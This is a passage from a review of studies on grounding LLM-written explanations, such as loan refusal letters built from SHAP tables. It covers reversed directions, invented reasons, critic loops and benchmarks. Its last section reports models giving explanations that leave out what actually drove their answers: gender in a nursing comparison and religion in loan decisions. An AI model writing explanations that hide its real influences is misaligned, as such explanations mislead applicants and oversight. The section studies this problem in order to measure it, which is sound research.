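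In the student data, the models most often restored the effect of past failures, where the reversed sign was hardest to justify. This habit is not a safety feature, because it also makes a narrative wrong when the table is right but surprising. In one case from He and Martens, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the language model wrote that it lowered the chance. The prompt contains nothing to show whether an odd sign comes from a programming mistake or from a real quirk of the prediction model, like the one that makes unknown savings lower our applicant's risk.

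A table can also be free of mistakes and still not be the only reasonable one. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula:

$$\text{score}=850+2.5\,h-15\,q-4\,d-100\,u$$

In this formula, $h$ is credit history (0 to 50), $q$ is the number of credit inquiries (0 to 10), $d$ is the number of delinquencies (0 to 24) and $u$ is the share of available credit in use (0 to 1). The formula gives the average size of each field's contribution. For example, values of $h$ lie an average of 12.5 from their midpoint, so history moves the score by an average of 2.5 × 12.5 = 31.25 points. Li then trained five kinds of model, all with low error, and computed SHAP values for each.

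| | Inquiries | History | Credit in use | Delinquencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known formula | 37.5 | 31.25 | 25 | 24 |
| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 24 | 22.4 |
| Support vector machine | 35.6 | 27.7 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 36.5 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Recurrent network | 41.8 | 31.4 | 23.7 | 22.1 |

The last two fields swap places in two of the five models. The swap is minor, since their true contributions differ by only one point. Each row may also describe its own model correctly. Li compares the tables with the formula that produced the scores, but a lender has to explain the model it used.

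The result matters more to anyone who reads such a table as a list of facts about borrowers. Another model, as accurate as our lender's, might also estimate our applicant's risk at 0.50, but with +0.12 for the term and +0.18 for income. The same applicant would then read, in a narrative accurate to that table, that income had mattered most.

### Selecting the evidence first

When the input is a long file, there may be no table to start from. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, have the language model choose its evidence before it writes anything. Their method has these steps:

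1. The model copies out the relevant passages. A program searches for each one in the source and drops any that it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into ordered groups, one for each planned sentence.
3. The model writes the text one sentence at a time. For each sentence it receives the next group, $C_{i+1}$, and the sentences so far, $s_{1:i}$, and it looks for the sentence that maximises $p(s_{i+1}\mid s_{1:i},C_{i+1})$.

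The groups then serve as the citations. In our example, the model might select "Loan term: 48 months" and "Income: 2,400 a month". If it also selected "Missed payments: 2", the program would find no such line in the form and drop it. The technique therefore rules out invented quotations.

This method doesn't rule out invented sentences. Slobodkin and colleagues compared two ways of using Gemini. One was a version of the method that merges the last two steps, and the other had Gemini cite whole documents as it wrote. Human judges recorded whether the citations fully supported each sentence and how long it took to check.

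| | Sentences fully supported | Time to check a text |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions, evidence first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Answers to questions, whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| News summaries, evidence first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| News summaries, whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds |

The lower score on summaries is partly due to the stricter test, since a whole document is more likely to contain a stray detail than a few selected words. About 42% of the 109 sentences that failed had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same sentence of the source or the next one. These details probably came from the surrounding text, which the model still has as input when it writes, with markers around the selected parts.

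Slobodkin and colleagues also trained smaller models for the task and forced them to select text verbatim through constrained decoding, in which a program blocks any next word that would depart from the source. An automatic checker found support for only 45 to 64% of the sentences these models then wrote. Small models write less reliably anyway, so the comparison with Gemini is imperfect, but exact copying in the first step didn't guarantee an accurate final text.

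The bigger problem for a refusal letter is that the model may select the wrong field. "Job: six years" is on our applicant's form, but a model could select it and write that six years in one job counted against the applicant. If a SHAP table exists, code can select the fields with the largest entries, but without one the model selects whichever fields look like reasons for refusal.

In *XplainLLM*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) base the selection on measured weights. They attach a second network to a language model that answers common-sense questions. The second network assigns attention weights to concepts from a large knowledge graph, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 then writes an explanation from the concepts with the highest weights. These concepts need not appear in the question. The weights also come from the two networks combined, so they are only indirect evidence about the language model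 itself.

### Checking the draft and revising it

The simplest way to repair a draft is to delete whatever fails a check. Baghershahi and colleagues' GSPELL does this when explaining graph neural networks, which classify an item using information about the items connected to it. In their Amazon data, the items are products, connected if people bought them together. GSPELL gives a language model a product's neighbours in batches, with instructions to mention only those neighbours, summarise each in one sentence, and answer yes or no on whether it supports the classification. A program then deletes any product that is absent from the part of the graph the network used.

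After this step, every product in the explanation is part of the input. However, the filter checks only the product's number, not what the language model wrote about it. In the published example, the model described one neighbour as "possibly a yoga mat or a resistance band", which is a guess. A similar filter for loan letters would delete the two missed payments but keep "you have held your job for only six months", because the form has a field for the job. Baghershahi and colleagues feed the network's internal representations into the prompt to get closer to its actual reasoning, but they say they offer no formal guarantee of causal faithfulness.

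He and Martens built a system that rewrites faulty claims instead of deleting them. It consists of several components, most of them prompts to a language model:

- The narrator writes the narrative and later revises it.
- The evaluator runs the extraction check on the draft and reports which fields have an error in rank, direction or value.
- The critic looks up the correct entries and states what to change. In one variant, code writes these instructions in full. In the other, a language model condenses them.
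- An optional coherence agent looks for awkward transitions and suggests changes to the wording or order.

For each revision, the narrator receives its original prompt, including the table, along with its last draft, the feedback, and an instruction to change only what the feedback addresses. Without the coherence agent, the process stops when the evaluator finds no errors or the system reaches its round limit.

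One such cycle could start with our applicant's faulty narrative: "The 48-month term raised your predicted risk the most. Your unknown savings raised it too, since we can't rule out that you have none. Your income of 2,400 a month also raised it slightly." The evaluator flags the rank and direction of savings and the rank of income as wrong. The rule-based critic then adds that savings lowered the risk and belongs third, and that income belongs second.

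The narrator then produces: "The 48-month term raised your predicted risk the most, followed by your income of 2,400 a month. Your savings are unknown, which lowered the risk somewhat, since people who leave this blank often have savings elsewhere." The draft scored 3/3 for values, 2/3 for directions and 1/3 for ranks, and the new version scores 3/3 on each. The applicant no longer has a reason to send in a bank statement. But the explanation after "since" is as baseless as the one it replaced. None of the three comparisons covers it, so the process stops there.

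To test the system, He and Martens used 100 starting narratives, 20 from each of five datasets. They had DeepSeek-V3 generate the set four times and kept the worst set to leave room for improvement. The table gives the number of narratives the evaluator still marked as inaccurate when the same language model filled every role.

| Feedback to the narrator | Claude Sonnet 4.5: start | After 1 revision | After 2 revisions | GPT-5, after 2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, after 2 | Mistral Medium 3.1, after 2 | Llama 3.3 70B, after 2 |
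|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator only | 30 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 23 |
| With critic | 30 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| With rule-based critic | 30 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| With critic and coherence agent | 30 | 20 | 28 | 25 | 21 | 47 | 28 |
| With rule-based critic and coherence agent | 30 | 22 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 41 | 35 |

Whether the critic helps depends on the model. Claude and GPT-5 could usually work out a correction when told only where the error was. DeepSeek often couldn't: of the 14 narratives still marked after two revisions without a critic, ten had failed because the feedback did not give the right answer. Even Claude never corrected the applicant's savings value in one German Credit narrative, although the feedback marked it as wrong and the correct value was in the prompt's table. With either critic, all the values in Claude's credit narratives were correct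 by the second revision. The two critics performed similarly, so it makes sense to have code write the instructions and save the cost of a language model.

The counts should be read with some caution because the evaluator also raises false alarms. He and Martens read Claude's narratives that were still marked and concluded that the versions with and without a critic were about equally good. One reason for the apparent gap is that the critic's instructions limited the narrator to reordering sentences. Without them, Claude could reword the text and used phrases such as "the second most impactful factor", which were easier for the evaluator to interpret.

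In another case, the fields already appeared in the right order, but the evaluator ranked the last one second because the sentence about it began with "most critically". The critic's feedback specified the order already in place, and the narrator's text did not change.

Errors that the evaluator misses are a more serious problem, because the same evaluator guides the revisions and scores the results. When it misses an error, the revisions stop and the narrative counts as a success. He and Martens left such misses out of their analysis, relying on the earlier, easy test with shuffled tables. The true number of inaccurate narratives could therefore be higher or lower than three.

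The coherence agent undid most of the gains. It tends to suggest grouping all the favourable fields, which breaks the order of importance, and sometimes reversing a field's direction so that the text agrees with common sense. In one credit narrative, it suggested placing a sentence about other instalment plans after all the positive factors. These versions of the system also keep revising narratives that are already accurate, which gives the agent more chances to introduce errors. It would very likely flag the sentence about our applicant's savings. A lender that cares about style could edit for fluency first and check the text against the table last, although the experiment did not test that order.

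When He and Martens allowed nine revisions with the rule-based critic, most models made nearly all their progress in the first two, and Llama levelled off after about six. The evaluator still flagged 27 narratives across the five models, and manual review found that 23 of these were false alarms. The majority vote among five evaluators reduced such mistakes overall and left Claude's evaluator-only version with one inaccurate narrative, the one with the wrong savings value. But voting made some of DeepSeek's results worse, apparently because DeepSeek was the most accurate of the five evaluators and the others could outvote it. DeepSeek had been right in 13 of 18 cases where the vote was wrong.

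The length and quality of the first draft mattered more. When each narrative covered eight fields instead of four, GPT-5's final rank accuracy fell from 0.968 to 0.829 and Mistral's from 0.980 to 0.808, while Claude and DeepSeek lost only one or two points. DeepSeek achieved the only perfect score in the study when it started from the best available drafts. The drop with eight fields should matter less for refusal letters, since US guidance already discourages giving more than four reasons.

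### Training and reranking

A system can also produce many drafts and keep the best, instead of repairing one. An early example is *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018), which deals with explanations of why a classifier assigned a photograph to a particular bird species. An existing model justified the species by visual features, for instance calling a bird a cardinal because of its red beak and black face. Its training had rewarded it for mentioning features that distinguish species. A model can earn that reward by writing "red beak" for every cardinal, whether or not the beak is visible in the photograph.

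Hendricks and colleagues sampled 100 sentences for each picture and split each one into phrases such as "red beak". A separate model located every phrase in the picture and scored the match. The scores aren't comparable across phrases, since a correct "yellow belly" may score lower than a correct "yellow eye" because a belly has vaguer edges. So they trained another network, the phrase-critic, to turn the phrases, locations and scores into a single score for the sentence. The system discarded sentences that were not fluent enough and kept the one with the highest score among the rest.

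The critic learned from pairs of sentences, one correct and one with altered details, such as "black head" for "red head". For each pair, training minimises

$$L=\max(0,\;S_{\text{wrong}}-S_{\text{right}}+1)$$

where $S_{\text{right}}$ and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ are the scores of the two sentences. The loss reaches zero only when the correct sentence scores at least one point higher. Sentences borrowed from other pictures made poor training material, because they were often either obviously wrong or accidentally right. For loan letters, the equivalent would be to change "48 months" to "36 months", or "raised" to "lowered".

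People then judged the chosen sentences for 2,000 pictures. With the phrase-critic, 62% of sentences were correct in every phrase, compared with 52% when the system chose by fluency alone and 50% when it averaged the raw location scores. The share of correct phrases rose only from 76.6% to 78.0%, which suggests that wrong phrases were nearly as common as before but were concentrated in fewer sentences. Nearly four in ten explanations still contained an error, such as "red beak" for a bird with a black beak that was holding a red fruit.

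In a separate test on captions with one wrong word, the critic was 87% accurate at detecting whether a caption contained an error. It identified the wrong word 74% of the time and the right replacement only half the time.

Reranking can't guarantee that any particular kind of error is excluded, and it can only choose from the drafts it gets. gpt-4o-mini never correctly described values like our applicant's unknown savings, so a hundred of its drafts might all get them wrong. A critic with access to the table could supply the correction. Reranking also depends on how good the score is. Chen and colleagues choose among stored explanations by a weighted score for qualities such as faithfulness and accuracy, but GPT-4 produces the score by rating the text, without testing the model that gave the answer.

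The phrase-critic has a similar limit because it compares the sentence with the picture, not with the classifier. Hendricks and colleagues say they aim for "rationalizations", meaning evidence that would justify the decision, rather than an account of what happened inside the network. Even if the classifier had recognised the cardinal by the branches behind it, "red beak" would get a high score as long as the beak was red.

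## Whether grounding reduces unsupported claims

The second premise in the argument for grounding is that requiring a model to name an input field for each claim reduces unsupported claims. Testing this means comparing explanations of the same cases written with and without the requirement. Most published error rates instead come from studies in which every explanation is grounded and the researchers count the mistakes that remain. If our lender finds a false statement in 5% of its grounded letters, it knows how carefully to check them, but not whether 4% or 40% of letters written with its old prompt would have contained one.

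### The same cases with and without a strict instruction

*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (May 2026) reports the largest comparison. The researchers used three datasets, StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, in which phones and other devices logged the behaviour of US college students. They selected 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood fell at least one standard deviation below that student's own recent average, and asked language models what might have caused the unusual day. This is like asking why our applicant wanted a 48-month term. The form records the term but nothing about the reason, so almost any answer goes beyond the record.

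The study generated 18 explanations for each day, one for every combination of three models, three amounts of evidence and two prompts, for a total of 14,922. The smallest amount of evidence was three days of activity, sleep and mood. The next added signals such as phone use and conversations, and the largest added context such as deadlines or location. The open prompt asked for possible causes. The bounded prompt contained the same data and told the model to use only the listed evidence, treat missing values as missing, separate observation from interpretation, and hedge where support was weak. Because the open prompt also included a soft reminder to separate observation from interpretation, the study compares a mild instruction with a strict one and may understate the strict one's effect.

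Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every explanation on 16 yes-or-no items for epistemic overreach, the researchers' term for implying more than the evidence can justify. The items include naming an unsupported cause, overstating certainty, and inferring a psychological state. The score is the share of items marked yes. The table shows average scores with the open prompt and then with the bounded one.

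| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

In StudentLife, the strict instruction cut the average number of faults per explanation from 2.7 to 1.6. The scores look low partly because seven of the 16 items rarely applied. Four concern the timing of events, which the models almost never got wrong, and three concern missing data. An explanation with all nine remaining faults would score only 9/16, or 0.56.

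GPT-5-nano made the most unsupported claims without the grounding instruction. The instruction also helped it most, reducing those claims by around 60%, compared with only 6 to 18% for Qwen. So a lender can't assume that a prompt that works well with one model will work well with another.

In five of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and amount of evidence, bounding raised the score. Three of these increases were statistically significant, all for Llama: from 0.023 to 0.038 and from 0.016 to 0.025 in GLOBEM, and from 0.016 to 0.026 in CollegeExperience. These are relative increases of 51 to 67%, but they amount to only one extra fault in every four to seven explanations. Llama's explanations already had very few faults to correct in those cases. Telling a model to separate observation from interpretation may also prompt it to add an interpretation where it would otherwise have given none.

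Giving the models more evidence reduced unsupported claims less reliably than using a stricter prompt. With the open prompt, average scores in StudentLife stayed at about 0.17 regardless of the amount of evidence, but as evidence increased they fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience. Those drops came from Llama and Qwen. With the bounded prompt, GPT-5-nano's score was higher with the most evidence than with the least in all three datasets (0.089 against 0.064 in GLOBEM, for example).

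The researchers attribute this to context giving a model more material for a story. A deadline in the calendar makes stress plausible without showing that the student was stressed. If our loan form had a fifth field, "purpose: car repair", the letter might mention unexpected costs straining the applicant's budget. The model could cite a field for every such claim, but the form still wouldn't support it.

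Causes made up the largest share of the overreach, though less than half of it. With the open prompt, the judge marked 30 to 39% of the items on unsupported causes, 23 to 26% of those on confidence and 17 to 22% of those on diagnosing the person. Bounding reduced causal and diagnostic claims more consistently than confident wording. It also left some causal claims in place but hedged. "This may reflect fatigue" is as unsupported as "this reflects fatigue" if the record contains nothing about fatigue. For example, one student was barely active on a day with almost 14 hours of sleep. Under the strict prompt, Llama wrote that nobody could determine the reason conclusively, then suggested some anyway, and received five marks.

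None of the items covers whether the record itself makes sense, so an explanation could quote a field accurately and still repeat an impossible number. For example, one day in GLOBEM counted as a night of poor sleep although its sleep field read 25.67 hours, presumably because of data processing. GPT-5-nano described the value as unusual for that student and suggested possible reasons for it.

### How far to trust the judge

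Two of the researchers independently marked 100 of the explanations, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach. They agreed on 86.3% of individual items, but chance agreement would also be high because most items get a "no". Two people who each marked a random 15% of items would agree about 75% of the time. The researchers' overall scores for the same explanation differed by an average of 0.091, which is more than the improvement in any of the three datasets. These figures measure agreement between the two researchers, not how often either of them agreed with Claude.

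Random disagreement has little effect on the comparison because it averages out over thousands of explanations, but a consistent bias would be a bigger problem. The bounded prompt instructs the model to hedge and to mention missing data, and the rubric has items on both. A judge that gave too much credit for cautious wording would therefore favour the bounded text even where its claims were no better supported. Such a bias may explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it, because causal claims fell more consistently than confident wording did, and a bias towards cautious language should have produced the opposite pattern.

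The bigger limitation is that all three models are small. The study gives good evidence that a strict instruction reduces unsupported causes in small models, and weaker evidence about the size of the effect in larger ones.

### Examples and templates

Worked examples give a model information that an instruction does not. In *Mind the XAI Gap*, Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) gave the same models no worked examples, one, or several. They used fitness-tracker data in which a separate program had assigned each record to a group with positive or negative well-being. A worked example contained one record, its group, and an attribution table from LIME, a method that approximates a model near a single record with a much simpler one. The language model then had to rank the fields for a new record without seeing that record's table. In our lender's case, this would mean showing the model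 a previous applicant's SHAP values and asking it to estimate our applicant's.

The researchers compared the model's ranking with LIME's by rank correlation, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation.

| | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Without examples, the models' ideas about which fields mattered were close to useless. The improvement is striking, but it is based on 20 records. If LIME ranks the fields similarly for most records, a language model could also do well by copying the order in the example, and a correlation alone can't rule that out. For our applicant, a copied order would be wrong if the model being explained treated the two people differently. Paraschou and colleagues also treat the correlation as a sign of fewer hallucinations, but it is indirect evidence at best,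 since a text can rank every field correctly and still invent a reason for each. LLaMA3's explanations also became slightly less grammatical, going from no errors to 0.81 per text.

*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) compared explanations that a language model wrote without an attribution table with the SHAP values for 14 intensive care patients. In 13 cases the explanation argued in the same direction as the predicted risk, so it was consistent in Ye and Durrett's sense. Only seven explanations mentioned any of the fields with the largest SHAP values. The sample is very small, but the result is what one would expect if the model had to guess which fields mattered.

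*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of writing answers from the same material. People had asked a system questions about loan and diabetes predictions, and the system had answered from fixed templates. An OpenAI model then answered the same questions, with instructions to rely solely on the information in the prompt. Nine experts and 11 laypeople rated the template and model answers for factual correctness on a scale of 1 to 5.

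| Explanation based on | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Changes that would alter the decision | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| A text about the subject | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| All | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

The experts saw no significant difference where the model only had to rephrase a text, but a very large one for SHAP values. The system had presented those values as a bar chart, flipped so that positive bars pointed towards a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes followed the usual convention instead and reversed the directions.

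The experts barely agreed on correctness. The three most consistent reached 0.018 overall on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so small gaps in the table mean little. The gap for SHAP values is more believable because it is over two points and the reversed bars account for it. It fits the expectation that using code to fill in "raised" or "lowered" prevents an error that an instruction only makes less likely.

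### Errors that remain with the table in the prompt

The remaining evidence consists of error counts without a comparison. In autumn 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues generated narratives with five models, using 100 cases from each of four datasets and a prompt that contained the three largest SHAP values. The datasets cover credit, employee turnover, school results and law school, and every case had received an unfavorable decision. They measured how often the values, directions and ranks in each narrative matched the SHAP table, excluding any that the narrative didn't state.

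| Model | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

All five models copied values well, and they stated the predicted risk correctly in every narrative except some of ministral-14b's on employees. The narratives mentioned 94 to 99.9% of the top three fields, whereas only seven of the 14 intensive care explanations named any influential field. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but this suggests that a table is very effective at getting the right fields into the text, since the model only has to read the names off a list.

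Ranks were worse, though 82% of the rank errors only put the correct three fields in the wrong order. The direction errors are more serious. About 86% of them presented a field that had helped the person as a reason for the bad decision. The two smallest models made this mistake on 51 to 59% of helpful fields, and claude-sonnet-4-6 made it on 3%. These percentages imply that roughly 40 to 50% of the top fields were helpful, so labeling every field as harmful would have got 50 to 60% of the directions right. gpt-4o-mini's 71% is not much better, given that its prompt contained the correct answers.

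Van den Bulck and colleagues read the faulty narratives and found two ways the errors arise. In one, the model follows associations from its training instead of the table. gpt-4o-mini put the checking account first in its credit narratives whatever the SHAP values were, apparently because checking accounts seem important in lending.

In the other, the top fields give no reason for the bad decision, and the model invents one. For a third of the students, all three of the top fields had lowered the predicted risk of failing. These students still had to take remedial classes because the school in the scenario assigned them to anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more. Suppose our lender also set its limit at 0.10 instead of 0.40. Three helpful fields could lower an applicant's risk from the base value of 0.30 to 0.15, and the applicant would still be refused. An accurate letter would say that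 the fields had helped and that the limit was very strict. But the prompt in the study required the model to explain why the student had received the bad decision, and both Mistral models described helpful fields as risks, as with the students who had never failed a class but were told about past challenges.

A better model largely fixes both mechanisms, but it costs more. The provider charged $7.50 per million units of output for claude-sonnet-4-6, against $0.30 for gpt-4o-mini and $0.10 for ministral-14b. An institution that wants to keep applicants' data on its own machines may also have to use one of the smaller models.

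The study can't show how much the table helped, because the models had one for every narrative. If they had seen only the application and the verdict, they would have had to rely on their expectations, and would very likely have gotten more of the directions wrong. For gpt-4o-mini, the difference might be fairly small.

### Whose explanations go wrong

A model that makes the same mistakes for everyone can still treat groups unequally if the field values that trigger the mistakes are more common in some groups. In the employee data, having one to five years of experience triggered gpt-4o-mini's error about work experience, and 53% of the women were in that range, compared with 26% of the men.

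| What the narrative had to get right | Model | Share correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the top field, employees | gpt-4o-mini | Women: 37% | Men: 70% |
| Direction of the top field, employees | gpt-4o-mini | Aged 21–30: 34% | Aged 31 and over: 67% |
| Which field came first, credit | gpt-4o-mini | Women: 65% | Men: 90% |
| All directions, students | mistral-large-2512 | Poor health: 83% | Good health: 92% |
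| All directions, students | ministral-14b | Poor health: 56% | Good health: 75% |

Van den Bulck and colleagues presented the younger employees as older, changing only the label, to test whether the model was reacting to the group itself. The label made little difference: the share of correct directions went from 34% to 32%. Hiding age, sex and health didn't solve the problem and could make it worse. With those attributes hidden, gpt-4o-mini replaced employees' real answers about outside job offers in 20 of 38 cases, up from six, and the share of correct values in women's narratives fell from 95.6% to 84.2%.

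The researchers found 19 significant disparities in how accurately the explanations matched the table. None involved claude-sonnet-4-6 or gpt-4.1, which made too few errors for a pattern to appear. With 100 cases per dataset, the researchers could have missed smaller differences.

The gender label did affect tone. The narratives gpt-4.1 wrote were slightly less positive about schoolboys than schoolgirls, and relabelling girls as boys lowered the tone to the boys' level. Both versions would pass an accuracy check.

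### Grounding in long documents

For inputs longer than a form or a table, the usual benchmark is FACTS Grounding, which gives a model a document and a request and requires an answer based only on the document. Other language models then mark the answer in two stages (Google DeepMind, 2024). The first stage rejects answers that don't properly address the request, and the second rejects any remaining answer that the document doesn't fully support. Without the first stage, a vague answer such as "the document discusses several factors" would pass easily.

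In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, from December 2025, the scores were:

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI evaluations. Newer models don't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro did worse on grounding than its predecessor, by more than the margin of error, even though it had the highest overall score in the wider set of tests.

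GPT-4.1 did much worse on the benchmark than in the narrative study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, where it copied 99.8% of values correctly. This is partly because a single unsupported claim makes a whole answer fail the benchmark. If an answer makes ten claims and each has an independent 92% chance of being supported, fewer than half of answers will be free of errors. Evasive answers also lower the score. The rest of the gap is presumably because finding and restating information in a long document is harder than reading three rows of a table. A lender that explains decisions from whole case files should expect results closer to the benchmark's than to the narrative study's.

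This figure too counts the errors that remain with grounding, since a document was supplied for every answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the same leaderboard's test of facts from memory, but this doesn't show that the document made it less accurate, because the two tests use different questions.

### Which errors fall, and the costs

Grounding does seem to reduce unsupported claims about plain values and about which fields mattered. Under any of these methods, the letter to our applicant would probably not invent two missed payments, and a model given the SHAP table would very likely mention the loan term. Whether the letter correctly says which way each feature pushed the decision depends more on the model writing it. With the table, a strong model gets nearly all the directions right, but a weak one reverses many of the surprising ones, which are those the applicant most needs the table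 to explain. Invented reasons are the hardest to eliminate. Strict prompts reduced unsupported causes in explanations of the sensing data but didn't remove them, and the studies of narratives mostly don't count them.

The easiest way for a model to avoid unsupported claims is to make fewer claims. In the sensing audit, one explanation with a perfect score listed a student's activity, sleep and mood, noted cautiously that the sleep was below average, and gave no cause, which was right because the data couldn't establish one. A lender has less freedom to abstain because the law requires it to state its principal reasons, yet a letter that listed only the four fields and the refusal would also get a perfect score. Measures of overreach should therefore be paired with a second measure, such as the first stage of FACTS Grounding or a count of the influential fields the text mentions.

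Stricter methods can also make explanations less useful to readers. The experts who preferred Feustel and colleagues' templates for correctness rated them 2.94 for usefulness and the language model 4.19. Laypeople rated the templates 2.49 and the model 3.94, and they preferred the model's answers even on SHAP values, where it made the most mistakes. Some of the templates were clumsily written, so better ones might narrow the gap.

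Disclaimers also take up space in an explanation. Van den Bulck and colleagues limited narratives to 250 words, and in the law school data claude-sonnet-4-6 sometimes used part of that to say that gender and race had "played no role in this decision". The statement was true and supported by the prompt, but the model added it for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. Narratives with the disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the fields outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for those without it. When the researchers hid race and gender, the share of these fields mentioned for non-white applicants rose from 14.7% to 28.0%.

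## Whether the cited inputs drove the decision

The third premise is that the decision depended on the fields an explanation names. Testing it requires changing the input and checking whether the decision changes. The test matters most for self-explanations and for citations that a language model adds to its own answer, because neither comes with an attribution table.

### Two candidates for a nursing job

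Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The researchers asked 100 times, then swapped only the genders and asked again.

| | A is a man, B is a woman | A is a woman, B is a man |
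|---|---|---|
| Model chose A | 26% | 70% |
| Model chose B | 74% | 30% |
| Explanations that cited traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations that cited age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations that cited gender | 0% | 0% |

One explanation was that only B's description mentioned problem-solving. After the swap, another was that A, at 54, probably had more experience. These details are in the descriptions, so checking the explanations against them would reveal few errors. But the swap alone cut B's share from 74% to 30%, and no explanation mentioned gender.

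The differences that the explanations did cite, age and traits, had little combined effect. A woman won 74% of the time with B's age and traits and 70% with A's, a gap that could easily be chance. Age and traits may still have had larger effects that cancelled out, since the swap always changed them together.

Newer models also leave influences out of their explanations, although the measured effects are often smaller. *Biases in the Blind Spot* tests attributes that real applications might contain, rather than hints that researchers plant in a prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 received pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model refused the first application, citing the debt-to-income ratio, then approved the second, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved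 members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In pairs where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion.

An effect of 3.7 points probably means that the sentence made no difference to most applicants, so it was correct to leave it out of their explanations. Neither a single letter nor a test on a handful of applications would reveal the problem.

### Complete and sound, by degrees

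*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) defines completeness and soundness in causal terms. It divides the input into concepts, such as the candidates' ages or genders. An explanation is complete if it credits every concept that has a causal effect on the answer, and sound if every concept it credits has such an effect. A concept that affects the answer but isn't credited is a "hidden concept". Gender was a hidden concept in the nursing example, so those explanations were incomplete. Whether they were also unsound depends on whether age and traits had effects of their own.

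Taken literally, these definitions are very strict. A form with 21 fields may contain 15 that each move the prediction slightly, and then no letter with four reasons can be complete. Matton and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness by degrees, with two numbers for each concept $C$ in a question $x$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(C)=\frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{c'\in V'}D\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

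$$\mathrm{EE}(C)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c'\in V}P(\text{the explanation credits }C\mid x_{c\to c'})$$

The causal effect, CE, is the average change in the model's answers when the concept's value changes from $c$ to another value $c'$ in the set of alternatives $V'$. $P(Y\mid x)$ is the distribution of the model's answers, and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is how often the explanations cite the concept as a reason for the answer, averaged over $V$, the set containing the original value and the alternatives. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in the question. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite concepts that have large effects and rarely cite the others.

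Matton and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for $D$. Luo and colleagues use the simpler total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For gender in the nursing example, this distance is (0.44 + 0.44)/2 = 0.44, while EE is 0.

One test question from Matton and colleagues describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven. The model has to say which of them is generally incompetent, or answer that nobody can tell.

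| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: credited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

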